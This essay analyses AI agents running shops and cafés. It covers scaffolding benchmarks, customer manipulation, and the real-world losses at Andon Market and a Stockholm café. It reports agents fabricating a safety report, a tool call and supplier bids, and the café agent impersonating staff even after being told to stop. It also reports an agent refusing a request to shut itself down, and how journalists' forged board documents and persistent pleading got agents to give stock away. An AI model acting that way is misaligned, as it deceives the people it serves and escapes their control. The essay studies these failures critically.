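Hermes raised the average across the eight models by 53%. Without Qwen3.7-Max, the increase would be about 36%. The choice of model made a larger difference. The best model finished with six times as much as the worst with ReAct, and about three and a half times as much with Hermes.

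The two Qwen models, each tested with ReAct and Hermes, form a small version of the four-shop table. With ReAct they did equally well, so a developer who tested only that set-up would have seen no reason to pay for the stronger model. With Hermes, the stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, made twice as much as Qwen3.7-Plus. Hermes added about 39,000 yuan to the stronger model's result and 9,000 to the weaker one's, an interaction of 30,000 yuan. But the standard deviation of the stronger model's three Hermes runs was 55% of their average, so one or two lucky runs could account for much of the interaction.

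It is unclear which part of Hermes helped, because the experiment did not test the parts one at a time. Shi and colleagues emphasise the code tools, which suit models that tend to calculate. GPT-5.6 Sol used them to price its first 50 products at once, charging 1.7 times the cost or the cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher. But GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus gained 64% and 42% without running any code. Their gains must have come from the planning tools, the notes or the way Hermes shortens long histories.

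Hermes did not prevent some basic mistakes. One agent, running on Qwen3.7-Max, misremembered the end of the year as day 285 and stopped filling empty slots in the store. Another, running on Kimi K2.6, decided on day 104 that the business could not recover and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns.

Three people with no experience of online selling also ran the store and finished with an average of 217,610 yuan, 3.7 times as much as the best combination of model and scaffolding. A program that followed fixed rules made 24,480 yuan, beating half of the ReAct agents and two of the eight Hermes agents.

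### Polished scaffolding and plain scaffolding

Hermes looks impressive next to the results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent running on the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial scaffolding would give better results than METR's own. It used Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and have optimised for their own models.

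METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe is METR's own scaffolding, in which one agent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR then randomly resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but not by enough to rule out luck. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result. Earlier tests with three other models had found no large improvements either.

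The model mattered far more than the scaffolding. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Claudius in its first month, at about an hour, and that of Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at more than five hours. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but that would still leave at least a fourfold improvement.

Even so, METR's comparison doesn't show that a shop can do without scaffolding. All four programs let the model run commands and see the results, which is mostly what these tasks require, whereas Anthropic's first shop lacked some of the tools. METR also suggests that the commercial products work best when a person checks on them, which nobody did in the tests. GPT-5 with Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

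Sugiura and colleagues also found little difference between two similar programs that let a model run the coffee roaster by typing commands into a terminal. Across seven models, average income was 17% higher with the second program. Nearly all of the increase came from Opus 5.5, which earned $12,194 with the second program and $5,577 with the first. For the other six models together, the difference was 2%. Opus 5.5's gain may not be real, because its three runs with the second program had a standard deviation of $7,715. The rivals probably switched programs too, which would have changed the market as well as the roaster.

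### A perfect score in a puzzle game

The most striking gain from scaffolding in 2026 came outside business, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. The organisation ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on it in September with two harnesses. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that Astra scored 62.7% with the default harness and 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI. The higher-scoring run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000.

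The second harness carries the model's private reasoning over from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse what it has learned about a puzzle instead of working it out again a few moves later. Because the model and the games were unchanged, the comparison is unusually clean evidence that scaffolding can make a large difference to a very strong model's performance.

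Keeping a record of its reasoning would also help an agent run a shop, but only where forgetting is the problem. The puzzle's rules don't change once the agent has found them, and the game has no customers who plead for discounts. A shopkeeping agent with a perfect record of its reasoning could still decide that a customer deserved a free tungsten cube, so the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is no reason to expect a similar jump in profit.

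### How quickly did the gains come?

Anthropic's shop took about half a year to begin its unbroken run of profitable weeks, and Anthropic released two new Sonnet models in that time. Changing the scaffolding alone could have taken less time. Writing a rule about checking prices takes minutes, though noticing that the shop needed one took a month of bad quotes.

Ready-made scaffolding shortens this further. Shi and colleagues used Hermes with its default settings, without adapting it to their store, so any developer could have installed it and probably had it working within days. A typical agent in their simulation would then have earned perhaps a third to a half more. An owner can install Hermes only once, so this gain won't recur every few months.

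Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in late May, and average assets in Fan and colleagues' simulation were nearly twice as high with the newer model. The owner has to do very little to get such a gain, but can't choose when it arrives. However, moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have lost money on Vending-Bench 2.

The quickest change was to adjust how much a model reasons before it acts, which developers can usually do without changing the model or the scaffolding. In the coffee market, Sonnet 5.5 earned $3,705 at its lowest reasoning setting and $15,925 at its highest, and Astra went from $4,538 to $14,369. Those increases are proportionally larger than the one Hermes gave Qwen3.7-Max. But more reasoning didn't always help, so an owner would have to try both lower and higher settings. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better at their low settings, and in the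 online-shop simulation GLM 5.2 made 301,000 yuan at "high" and only 115,000 at "max".

So agents did go quickly from losing money to making some, but their progress towards human results has been slower. In Shi and colleagues' store, beginners still made several times more than the best agent.

### Do newer models still need hand-built scaffolding?

The best models gained least from Hermes in percentage terms, which is roughly what we would expect if newer models needed less scaffolding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, the top two with ReAct, gained 29% and 12%, less than every other model except Kimi K2.6, which lost 4%. The weakest model gained 155%. The pattern disappears when the gains are measured in yuan, since Hermes added about 12,000 yuan to GPT-5.6 Sol's result and 10,000 to the weakest model's. Luck also exaggerates the percentages, because a model that had three bad runs with ReAct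 would probably have improved the next time with any scaffolding.

The coffee roasters show more clearly what is changing. Every model had the same terminal and could write its own programs, but only the two leaders made much use of this. Sonnet wrote small scripts that grouped its commands. Astra issued over half of its commands from its own trading program, which accepted offers above a minimum price, paid invoices on their due dates and listed unsold stock. Opus 5.5 kept a detailed ledger in a memo. The other five models typed commands one at a time.

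Astra's minimum price serves much the same purpose as the quoting procedure Anthropic had to write for Claudius. A strong model can now write that kind of rule itself, so developers have less reason to do so. But Astra still needed a terminal to run the program and somewhere to save it. Newer models seem to need fewer instructions about running a business and to make better use of general tools for calculating, remembering and automating work.

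Models don't reliably create their own scaffolding. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra, Sonnet and Opus all stopped writing scripts and issued each command individually. In the online-shop simulation, the 18 models made only 2.1% of their tool calls to the note store, even though the program regularly deleted their older messages. A developer who removes a hand-written rule because the new model is more capable should check that the model has replaced it with its own.

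Keeping every old rule can also cause problems. Claude Code instructs its model to use to-do lists for long tasks, and METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5 drew up a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suspects that the model tends to avoid unticking items it has already ticked. To-do lists help forgetful agents stay on course, but they can also keep more capable agents from changing course when they should, so it is worth running the business with and without the old scaffolding after each model upgrade.

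## Do the gains survive people who try to exploit the agents?

By late 2025, Anthropic's office shop was profitable in most weeks, but employees could still cheat it easily. Most customers only want to buy a drink at the listed price, so an agent that handles those sales well will make money even if anyone with a convincing story could persuade it to give away stock.

Average profit can hide this weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop earns $2 on each of 500 ordinary sales a month, and that once a year somebody talks the agent out of $6,000 of goods. The shop still makes $500 a month on average. But an owner who started with $1,000 would go bankrupt if that loss came in the first month.

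The average is also a poor predictor of what happens when the customers change. A cheat looks for weaknesses in the agent that honest customers would only find by accident, repeats whatever works and may tell friends. If the $6,000 trick happened every month instead of once a year, the same shop would lose $5,000 a month.

In one real case, an Andon Labs agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the customer then persuaded it to let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000, about three and a half times everything its seven machines had ever sold. The agent later cancelled its Happy Hour orders, but only because someone asked whether the sale made financial sense. The shop may therefore never have had to supply the goods.

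### Onions, a security guard and Big Mihir

In the second phase of Project Vend, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. The shop would pay him the difference if they cost more than 65 cents a pound, and he would pay the shop the difference if they cost less.

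Anthropic says that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. The contract was also a bad deal for the shop, which would have insured the engineer against a price rise without charging him. If onions had risen to $1.30 a pound, the shop would have owed him $260. It could have gained at most $260, and only if onions became free, while its possible loss had no limit. The CEO noticed neither problem, but cancelled the plan and apologised after another employee pointed out the law.

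The security job began when an employee told Claudius that several people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius only then mentioned that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. The CEO did not catch this error and may never have heard about the offer.

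The third episode happened while Andon Labs was preparing to introduce the CEO agent and Claudius was running a vote on its name. In a Latent Space interview, Petersson recalled that one man who had proposed a name convinced Claudius that Tim Cook had pledged the vote of every Apple employee. Claudius added 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy.

An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg" as a name for the CEO agent, and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic says that the project's overseers had to take control back from him, while Petersson remembers him resigning the next day. The CEO agent could not have caught the error because it was not yet in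 place.

The CEO caught none of the three errors, though only the onion contract really tested it. There, it contributed to the mistake by writing the terms. This fits the pattern in the shop's refunds, where the CEO usually accepted Claudius's view of a request.

Employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. Even a small request about how an agent writes its messages can change what it tries to achieve. At one of Andon Labs' other machines, a customer had asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent then gave far more weight to those scores than to profit. It gave the customer who bought the $50,000 of credit ten out of ten for both.

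### The newsroom test

Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking the shop, so in late 2025 the company lent a machine to The Wall Street Journal. New England Public Media's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), the introduction to a radio interview with the Journal's technology columnist Joanna Stern, presents the lesson as a warning to anyone who doesn't want to "lose a whole lot of money".

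Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the agent started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. At first a person approved its orders, and later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. It resisted pressure early on, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

The agent's resistance weakened after about 70 journalists got access to its Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, sent it more than 140 messages and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour experiment in which everything in the machine would be free. Another journalist then convinced it that charging for goods was against the newspaper's policy, and prices stayed at zero. Others got it to order wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had refused to buy.

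A PlayStation 5 costs several times the agent's $80 limit. Wilkins does not say how the order went through, but a person presumably approved it. If so, some of the loss came from people willing to let the joke continue. The journalists also knew they were testing a machine and would not get into trouble for emptying it.

The CEO agent stopped the free promotion and said it would wait for sales to come in. Long replied with forged documents in which the board suspended the CEO's decision-making power and halted all for-profit sales. The CEO resisted for a while, then gave in, and everything was free again. After three weeks the organisers ended the test with the business about $1,000 in debt. If that means $1,000 below zero, the agents had lost twice their starting money. By comparison, Claudius's first month in Anthropic's office cost about $200.

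According to Anthropic, the reporters tried both the phase one set-up, in which Claudius worked alone, and the phase two set-up, which had the CEO. Wilkins combines the two into one story and gives one figure for the debt, so we can't tell which set-up lost more. We can only compare how hard it was to get free goods. Claudius gave in to a long conversation and then to an unsupported claim about company policy. The CEO reversed the giveaway, and Long needed forged documents to get past it. That is an improvement, but it would have helped an owner little, because the stock ended up free again.

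Even with separate loss figures, we could not tell what the CEO contributed, because the second set-up also had a newer model and more tools. Anthropic had not added any special defences against manipulation, so the test shows that software and procedures built for ordinary trade did not protect the shop, but not how well it would have done with defences designed for the purpose.

Logan Graham of Anthropic nevertheless called the result "enormous progress". It may have been, compared with an agent that sold metal cubes at a loss to anybody who asked, but the shop still went bankrupt after three weeks.

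### A forged letter at Fortune

Vendo, the agent that Fortune's staff tested before the magazine's June 2026 conference, seems to have resisted tricks better. Like Anthropic's shop, it came from Andon Labs, whose technology runs on Claude, according to Fortune (2026), which doesn't name a version. The staff were meant to order supplies for attendees, but they immediately tried to break it.

Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana (legal in Arizona, where the conference took place) and edible insects. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead that mentioned senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

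Vendo may have refused the forged hotel letter because of what it asked for, whoever had written it. Petersson's reaction was relief that people could not get illegal goods so easily, which suggests that the editor wanted one of the forbidden items. The Journal's forged documents asked for something different, so comparing the two tests doesn't show that agents learned to recognise forgeries in the months between them. Claudius turned down requests for methamphetamine even in its first month, when it was giving discount codes to almost everyone. Developers train models hard to refuse dangerous requests, which don't include requests for free snacks.

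A better test would have used the same letterhead to request something innocent but expensive, such as 200 bottles of champagne on the hotel's account. It would also have given the editors more time, since Long needed 140 messages to get the free-for-all.

Vendo's main trouble came from the number of requests, which led it to lose orders and record purchases it had not made, without anyone having to lie to it. A malicious customer could cause the same confusion by sending many reasonable requests, and the false entries would then make later fraud easier. For example, if the records show that the shop has bought an item, a customer who never ordered it can ask for a refund.

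One journalist told Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. An agent running a shop should refuse such a request from a stranger, since otherwise any customer could close the business, but it would be alarming if it refused the owner. In August 2025, Andon Labs said none of its agents had ever refused to be shut down. Whether Vendo's refusal was sensible depends on whether it could distinguish the owner from a customer, and Lichtenberg does not say what information Vendo had about the person asking.

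### Too helpful or badly informed?

One explanation for these failures is that the agents were too eager to please, which Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame on training models to be helpful. The other is that the agents could not check what people told them. An agent that receives a document from "the board" through Slack may be unable to find out whether the board exists.

Some failures clearly come from eagerness to please. In 2025 Petersson asked one of the vending agents, running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent noted in its private reasoning that it didn't have the file and must not generate false data, but then decided to comply because the user was persistent. It sent him a made-up link and a summary of invented findings, including minor wear on the cabinet hinges, and claimed to have emailed him the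 report. Better information would not have helped, because the agent had already noted that it lacked the file.

Another agent, running on GPT-5, told Backlund that it had used a tool to fill an Amazon shopping cart. When he questioned this, it named the tool and listed its inputs, but the tool did not exist. Andon Labs found that nearly all its agents' deceptions were, like this one, inventions meant to satisfy a customer. These two agents ran on OpenAI models, so the problem was not limited to Claude.

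Missing information explains other cases better. Andon Labs' Slack software used to show its agents only a person's name. Some users copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Even a much less obliging agent might have obeyed an instruction that seemed to come from the people who ran it, although it should have questioned the price.

The Journal's tricks relied on both weaknesses. Long supplied a false claim, and the agents accepted it without proof. The onion contract is harder to classify. The model's training data very likely included the Onion Futures Act, because the law is popular trivia, but neither agent checked whether the contract was legal.

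Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by trying the same scripted tricks on an agent with and without a reliable way to check identities and company policies. If missing information is the main problem, false claims should fail once the agent can check them, while simple pleading should still work. If eagerness to please is the main problem, the agent often won't check, even when it can.

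### What each explanation implies

If the main problem is helpfulness, the remedy is a different model or different training. Petersson said on Latent Space that Andon Labs had wanted Claudius to behave like an entrepreneur, who might stock an item if five other people asked for it. Claudius instead bought whatever anyone requested. Petersson has seen this change with newer models, which developers train more heavily by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. The Journal's test dates from 2025, so current models might well resist its tricks for longer.

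But training an agent to be tougher may also make it treat honest people badly. Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids while earning a record profit in a simulated vending business. An owner wants a shopkeeper who is strict about money and honest with customers, but a score based only on profit doesn't measure honesty.

If the main problem is missing information, the remedies are easier and don't require a new model. The software can show the agent each person's account and role as well as their name. It can accept changes to company policy only through a channel that customers can't write to, so Long's documents would have had no effect, however official they looked. It can also limit each account to one vote, so that nobody can add 164,000 votes.

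A second AI is a poor substitute for these checks. Andon Labs runs oversight agents that read its shopkeepers' conversations and report misbehavior as it happens. To save money, the company shows each agent only a short stretch of messages, and the agent often can't tell whether what the shopkeeper says is true. The CEO had a similar problem with the forged documents. It was more suspicious than Claudius, but it does not appear to have had better evidence.

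A developer can also limit what the agent can do, whatever it believes. Software that blocked sales below cost would have prevented the one-dollar Cybertruck and the free-for-all. The MacBook order failed because a person still had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs plans to keep this human check on high-stakes actions until it trusts its models and controls to withstand manipulation.

With an $80 cap on each order, an agent could still spend all of a business's $1,000 in 13 orders, so spending per day or week should be capped too. A minimum price would not have caught the onion contract, which was not a sale. The owner could require a person's approval for anything other than buying and selling ordinary goods. That would have stopped the onion contract and the security job, but the agent would also be running less of the business on its own.

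### Human shopkeepers get cheated too

An agent that sometimes falls for a trick could still be good enough if it loses no more to cheats than a person would. Shoplifters steal from human shopkeepers every day, and fraudsters send companies false invoices and fake letters from the boss.

None of these tests compared the agents with human employees facing the same attempts. Andon Labs wrote that a human would never sell a Cybertruck for a dollar. That is surely true of an employee who wanted to keep the job, but it is less clear how a new employee would have treated a convincing letter from the board. The agents also faced an unusual number of attempts, several a day at Andon Labs' sites, from clever people who had nothing to lose. A human clerk answering 70 journalists on Slack for three weeks would probably make some mistakes too.

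Even so, a human clerk has some protection that these agents lacked. The clerk usually knows the boss and can phone to ask whether the letter is real. A clerk also grows impatient with someone who keeps asking for free goods, whereas the agent eventually gave in. And people are embarrassed to spend days lying to a shop assistant, or afraid of the police, but few seem to feel that way when they write to a machine.

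Tricks also spread more easily between agents. If thousands of shops ran on one model, a story that worked on one shop would probably work on many others. A swindler could practise in private on a copy of the model until the story worked. Fortune's editor used Claude to write the letter meant to fool a Claude-based agent.

Companies employ people who can be fooled, so they require two signatures for large payments, limit what junior employees can spend, and have different people approve and pay invoices. An owner could put the same controls around an agent today. With them, a gullible agent running a shop might lose a few drinks a week instead of the whole business. Many shops run by people already accept losses that small.

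## Do the same methods work in whole shops and cafés?

Spending limits and human approval can keep a vending machine's losses small. They help much less with a shop that has a lease and employees, because it loses money every day that it sells too little to cover rent and wages, even if nobody cheats it. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two such businesses, a gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each. The agents were good at setting up the businesses but much worse at running them. Both businesses have made large losses, according to the latest figures.

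### Money, tools and sub-agents

The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude. Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and gave Luna a debit card, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna's only instruction was to turn the money into a profitable business. Luna controls the bank account, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

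The café's agent, Mona, had $21,000 and at first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

According to Lichtenberg, both businesses have a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle purchasing, communication with customers, and logistics. Anthropic's shop also gave merchandise to a separate agent, and that division worked fairly well. But the jobs in a café overlap more than selling snacks and selling T-shirts do. An agent that orders food has to know what the kitchen can cook, and one that grants a day off has to know who else is working. None of the reports compares either business with a single-agent version or traces a mistake to a particular agent, so the controlled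 experiments on hierarchy remain better evidence of what the structure contributes.

### Setting up

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises a post by Andon Labs, reports that the agent, Mona, began by analysing the lease and listing tasks in order of priority. These included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Within days Mona had advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected applicants without enough specialty coffee experience, and arranged interviews. It hired two baristas, set up the electricity and internet, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

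Luna found painters and other contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. It also interviewed job applicants. When one remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face, but it did not always tell applicants it was an AI.

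An ordinary program could not have done this work, although Backlund thinks one could run a vending machine passably. The agents probably did well at this work because each task has an end and because other people notice when something is missing. For example, a landlord will ask for an unpaid deposit, but nobody tells an agent managing a café that the napkins it is about to order are already in the cupboard.

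Mona also caused problems for those other people. It secured a permit for outdoor seating, but its application to the Swedish police contained an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did it again in a different colleague's name.

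Petersson said at Fortune's conference in June that the Swedish labour authorities, among the strictest in Europe, had inspected the café and passed it, Lichtenberg reports. This is evidence that working conditions there were acceptable, but Mona was not solely responsible for them, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. In San Francisco, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it themselves, according to a Der Spiegel report that etailment cites.

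### Eggs, napkins and candles

Mona managed the café's supplies badly. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista came in on his day off to receive it. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

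*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on two stranger purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It then ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were going off. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame, along with some of the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

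Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, said Mona forgot old orders because its context window was limited. That could explain the napkins and perhaps the ten orders in two days. The remedy in Anthropic's shop was software that kept a record of orders and deliveries. It's unclear from the reports whether Mona had such a record, so we can't tell whether the remedy failed in the café or wasn't used.

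A record of past orders would not have stopped Mona from buying the eggs. Mona needed to know what equipment the kitchen had and to consider it before buying. Luna has similar trouble with its physical surroundings, which it sees only in photographs. It repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the shop's floor for a loose coaster and asks an employee to pick it up.

Luna's purchases were less absurd than Mona's, but it bought too many kinds of scented candle, and customers may not want much of the rest. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who compared the stock to "white elephant Christmas gifts". Luna also charges $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. It may have the opposite problem from Claudius, which underpriced goods to please its customers, but one book isn't much evidence.

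### The most lenient boss

Luna treated its staff with the same eagerness to please that cost Claudius money. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna replied with some version of "no worries". When one asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel.

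In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it before it acted. The developers could have made the software show the policy whenever a worker was late, as they had made Claudius research a price before quoting it. But Luna's duties are more varied than Claudius's, so the developers would need many more such rules, and they usually learn which rules they need after something has gone wrong.

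One clerk, Felix, told IEEE Spectrum that Luna was a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. Petersson finds it promising that the agent looks after its employees, though he notes that more ruthless models made more money in Andon Labs' tests. Stricter management might keep the shop open more often but make Luna a worse boss.

### The people who keep the shops open

Human employees unlock the doors, stock the shelves, make the coffee, greet customers and watch for shoplifters, as in any shop, but they also do part of the manager's job. Kaia Rivera, who works at Andon Market, told The New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation". Felix said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended.

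A barista in Stockholm also said that Mona would have struggled without someone there to correct things, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. The accounts don't show this help as supervision, since on paper the café employs two people to make coffee.

Andon Labs does more of the work. It signed the shop's lease, obtained the permits, and handles personnel matters, such as paying an employee whose shift Luna has cancelled. Its researchers evaluate Luna's messages to the staff. For the vending machines, agents watch conversations as they happen, and Andon Labs described a second check in its August 2025 safety report. The company periodically exports an agent's history in large overlapping chunks and has a reasoning model search them for misbehavior. This can reveal a problem that developed over weeks, but usually too late to stop a purchase.

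About two weeks after the opening, Luna responded on the shop's site to someone on the forum Hacker News who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. In the post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asked "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure of its strategy. The SFGate reporter wrote that Luna needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions. The logs would be better evidence than either account, particularly since Andon Labs' agents have recorded purchases that they never made.

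### Profit and loss

The latest figures for Andon Market date from mid-September 2026. After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Etailment puts the fees for running Luna at about $20,000, roughly equal to revenue, but SFGate says revenue was far below the fees. Entrepreneur wrote in August that Luna was "down $62,000", but $62,000 was more likely the remaining balance than the loss.

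The shop's real loss is almost certainly larger than the $40,000 fall in its balance. If $20,000 came in and the balance fell by $40,000, about $60,000 went out. Five months of rent ($37,500) and the AI fees ($20,000) would leave only $2,500 of that for stock, decoration and wages, but two full-time employees on $20 an hour would cost about $34,000 over the same period. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the bills from other funds. With rent, AI fees and wages included, the shop would have lost more than $70,000 before paying for stock.

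Luna estimated in April that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even, but actual sales averaged around $130. Even $500 a day would not cover the rent, the AI fees and two wages, so Luna seems to have left something out. It also told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely.

The café had a promising start, with about $4,700 of revenue in two weeks, but some of that may not recur. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they brought in more than a quarter of it.

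Ynet reported in August that Mona had spent about $38,000 and earned $9,000 in its first months running on Gemini. If these figures cover at least two months, average daily sales after the first two weeks were less than a third of what they were during those two weeks. Mona's original $21,000 plus its revenue comes to $30,000, so Andon Labs must have added money or paid some bills directly.

Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave more weight to the café's finances and ordered less. Ynet reports no revenue or costs since the switch, so it is unclear whether the new model reduced the losses. Orders would probably have fallen anyway, because the café already had 6,000 napkins and had paid its setup costs.

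In its September announcement of a new product, translated into French as *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Andon Labs attributes the early losses at both sites to rent and wages and says that newer models brought a qualitative improvement. Almost any failing shop could attribute its losses to rent and wages, since its sales are supposed to cover them. The newer models may have brought an improvement, but the company gives no figures showing how much they reduced the losses.

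### What Petersson expects

Petersson's view that humans could hardly do better than AI applies to vending machines. In the same conversation at Fortune's conference, he said that simpler operations go better, and that the café and the shop are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. He also admitted that a hundred simultaneous requests overwhelm an agent, as Fortune's staff had just found with Vendo. These statements are compatible if his view of vending machines assumes that few requests arrive at once.

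But the evidence for his claim about vending is mixed. Andon Labs says that Claude Opus 4 beat its human baseline in the vending simulation in May 2025, but the original baseline was one person playing once. For the second version of the simulation, the company calculates that a strong human strategy could earn nearly eight times what Claude Opus 4.6 made.

Petersson also estimated roughly at the conference when AI could run companies: now for vending, in perhaps two years for something like Walmart, and in perhaps five for health care. He attributed the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability rather than intelligence. Mona's problem with the oven fits that explanation, but forgetting an order or approving everyone's day off has little to do with regulation or the physical world, and the same agent would make those mistakes in an office. Walmart also has far more than a hundred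 things happening in parallel, so his two-year estimate must include time to solve the problem he had just described.

In June he told Fortune's audience that AI agents were already running real businesses without any human decision-makers. By August he sounded more cautious, telling The New York Times that the shop proved businesses should not give AI full control.

Petersson has a commercial interest in people believing that AI-run companies are close. He is chief executive of Andon Labs, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Pion, the product in the September announcement, is a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and his company has published many of its agents' most embarrassing mistakes. In an earlier blog post, *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, he also admits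 that he may believe very capable AI will arrive soon partly because he wants to be someone who believes it.

### What can one shop and one café show?

The shop and the café show that agents can find a painter, hire a barista and get a café registered at least once, with people on hand to help. Before 2026 it was reasonable to doubt this. The deployments also revealed failures that nobody had thought to put in a simulation, such as ordering eggs for a café with no stove.

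They are much weaker evidence about why the businesses lose money. A human manager with the same rent and $100,000 might also have lost $40,000 in the gift shop's first five months, and nobody has run either place with a human manager for comparison. Andon Labs has also changed models during the experiments, as it did in Anthropic's shop, and has not reported removing the sub-agents or memory tools to test their effect.

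Publicity also distorts the sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Some people surely visit because an AI runs it, and the startup that paid for a pastry may have wanted some of the attention. An AI-run shop that nobody had heard of might sell even less. But curious visitors don't always buy anything. In the hour before Felix spoke to IEEE Spectrum, two customers came in, and both left with free pins and stickers.

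These businesses sell little more than the old ones did. Andon Market took in about $20,000 in five months, while the seven vending machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total by August 2025. But the work is more varied, and now involves a lease, employees and regulators. The results therefore suggest that more varied businesses are harder for agents to run, but they are weak evidence of how agents would handle a hundred employees or a dozen sites. Some problems might ease with size, since a chain could spread Luna's $4,000 a month in fees over many shops. Others would probably get worse, because a chain has more orders to remember and fewer employees who can see everything the agent has missed.

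Petersson suggests that large companies build a "shadow copy", an AI that faces the same decisions as the real management but does not carry out its choices. This would be a safer test and would provide the human comparison that his shops lack, but it could not show how suppliers and employees would react to the AI's decisions. For Andon Market, the simplest comparison would be to give a person the same budget and empty shop for a few months and see whether they can sell enough candles to pay the rent.

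## Is incompetence at running organizations a lasting safety margin?

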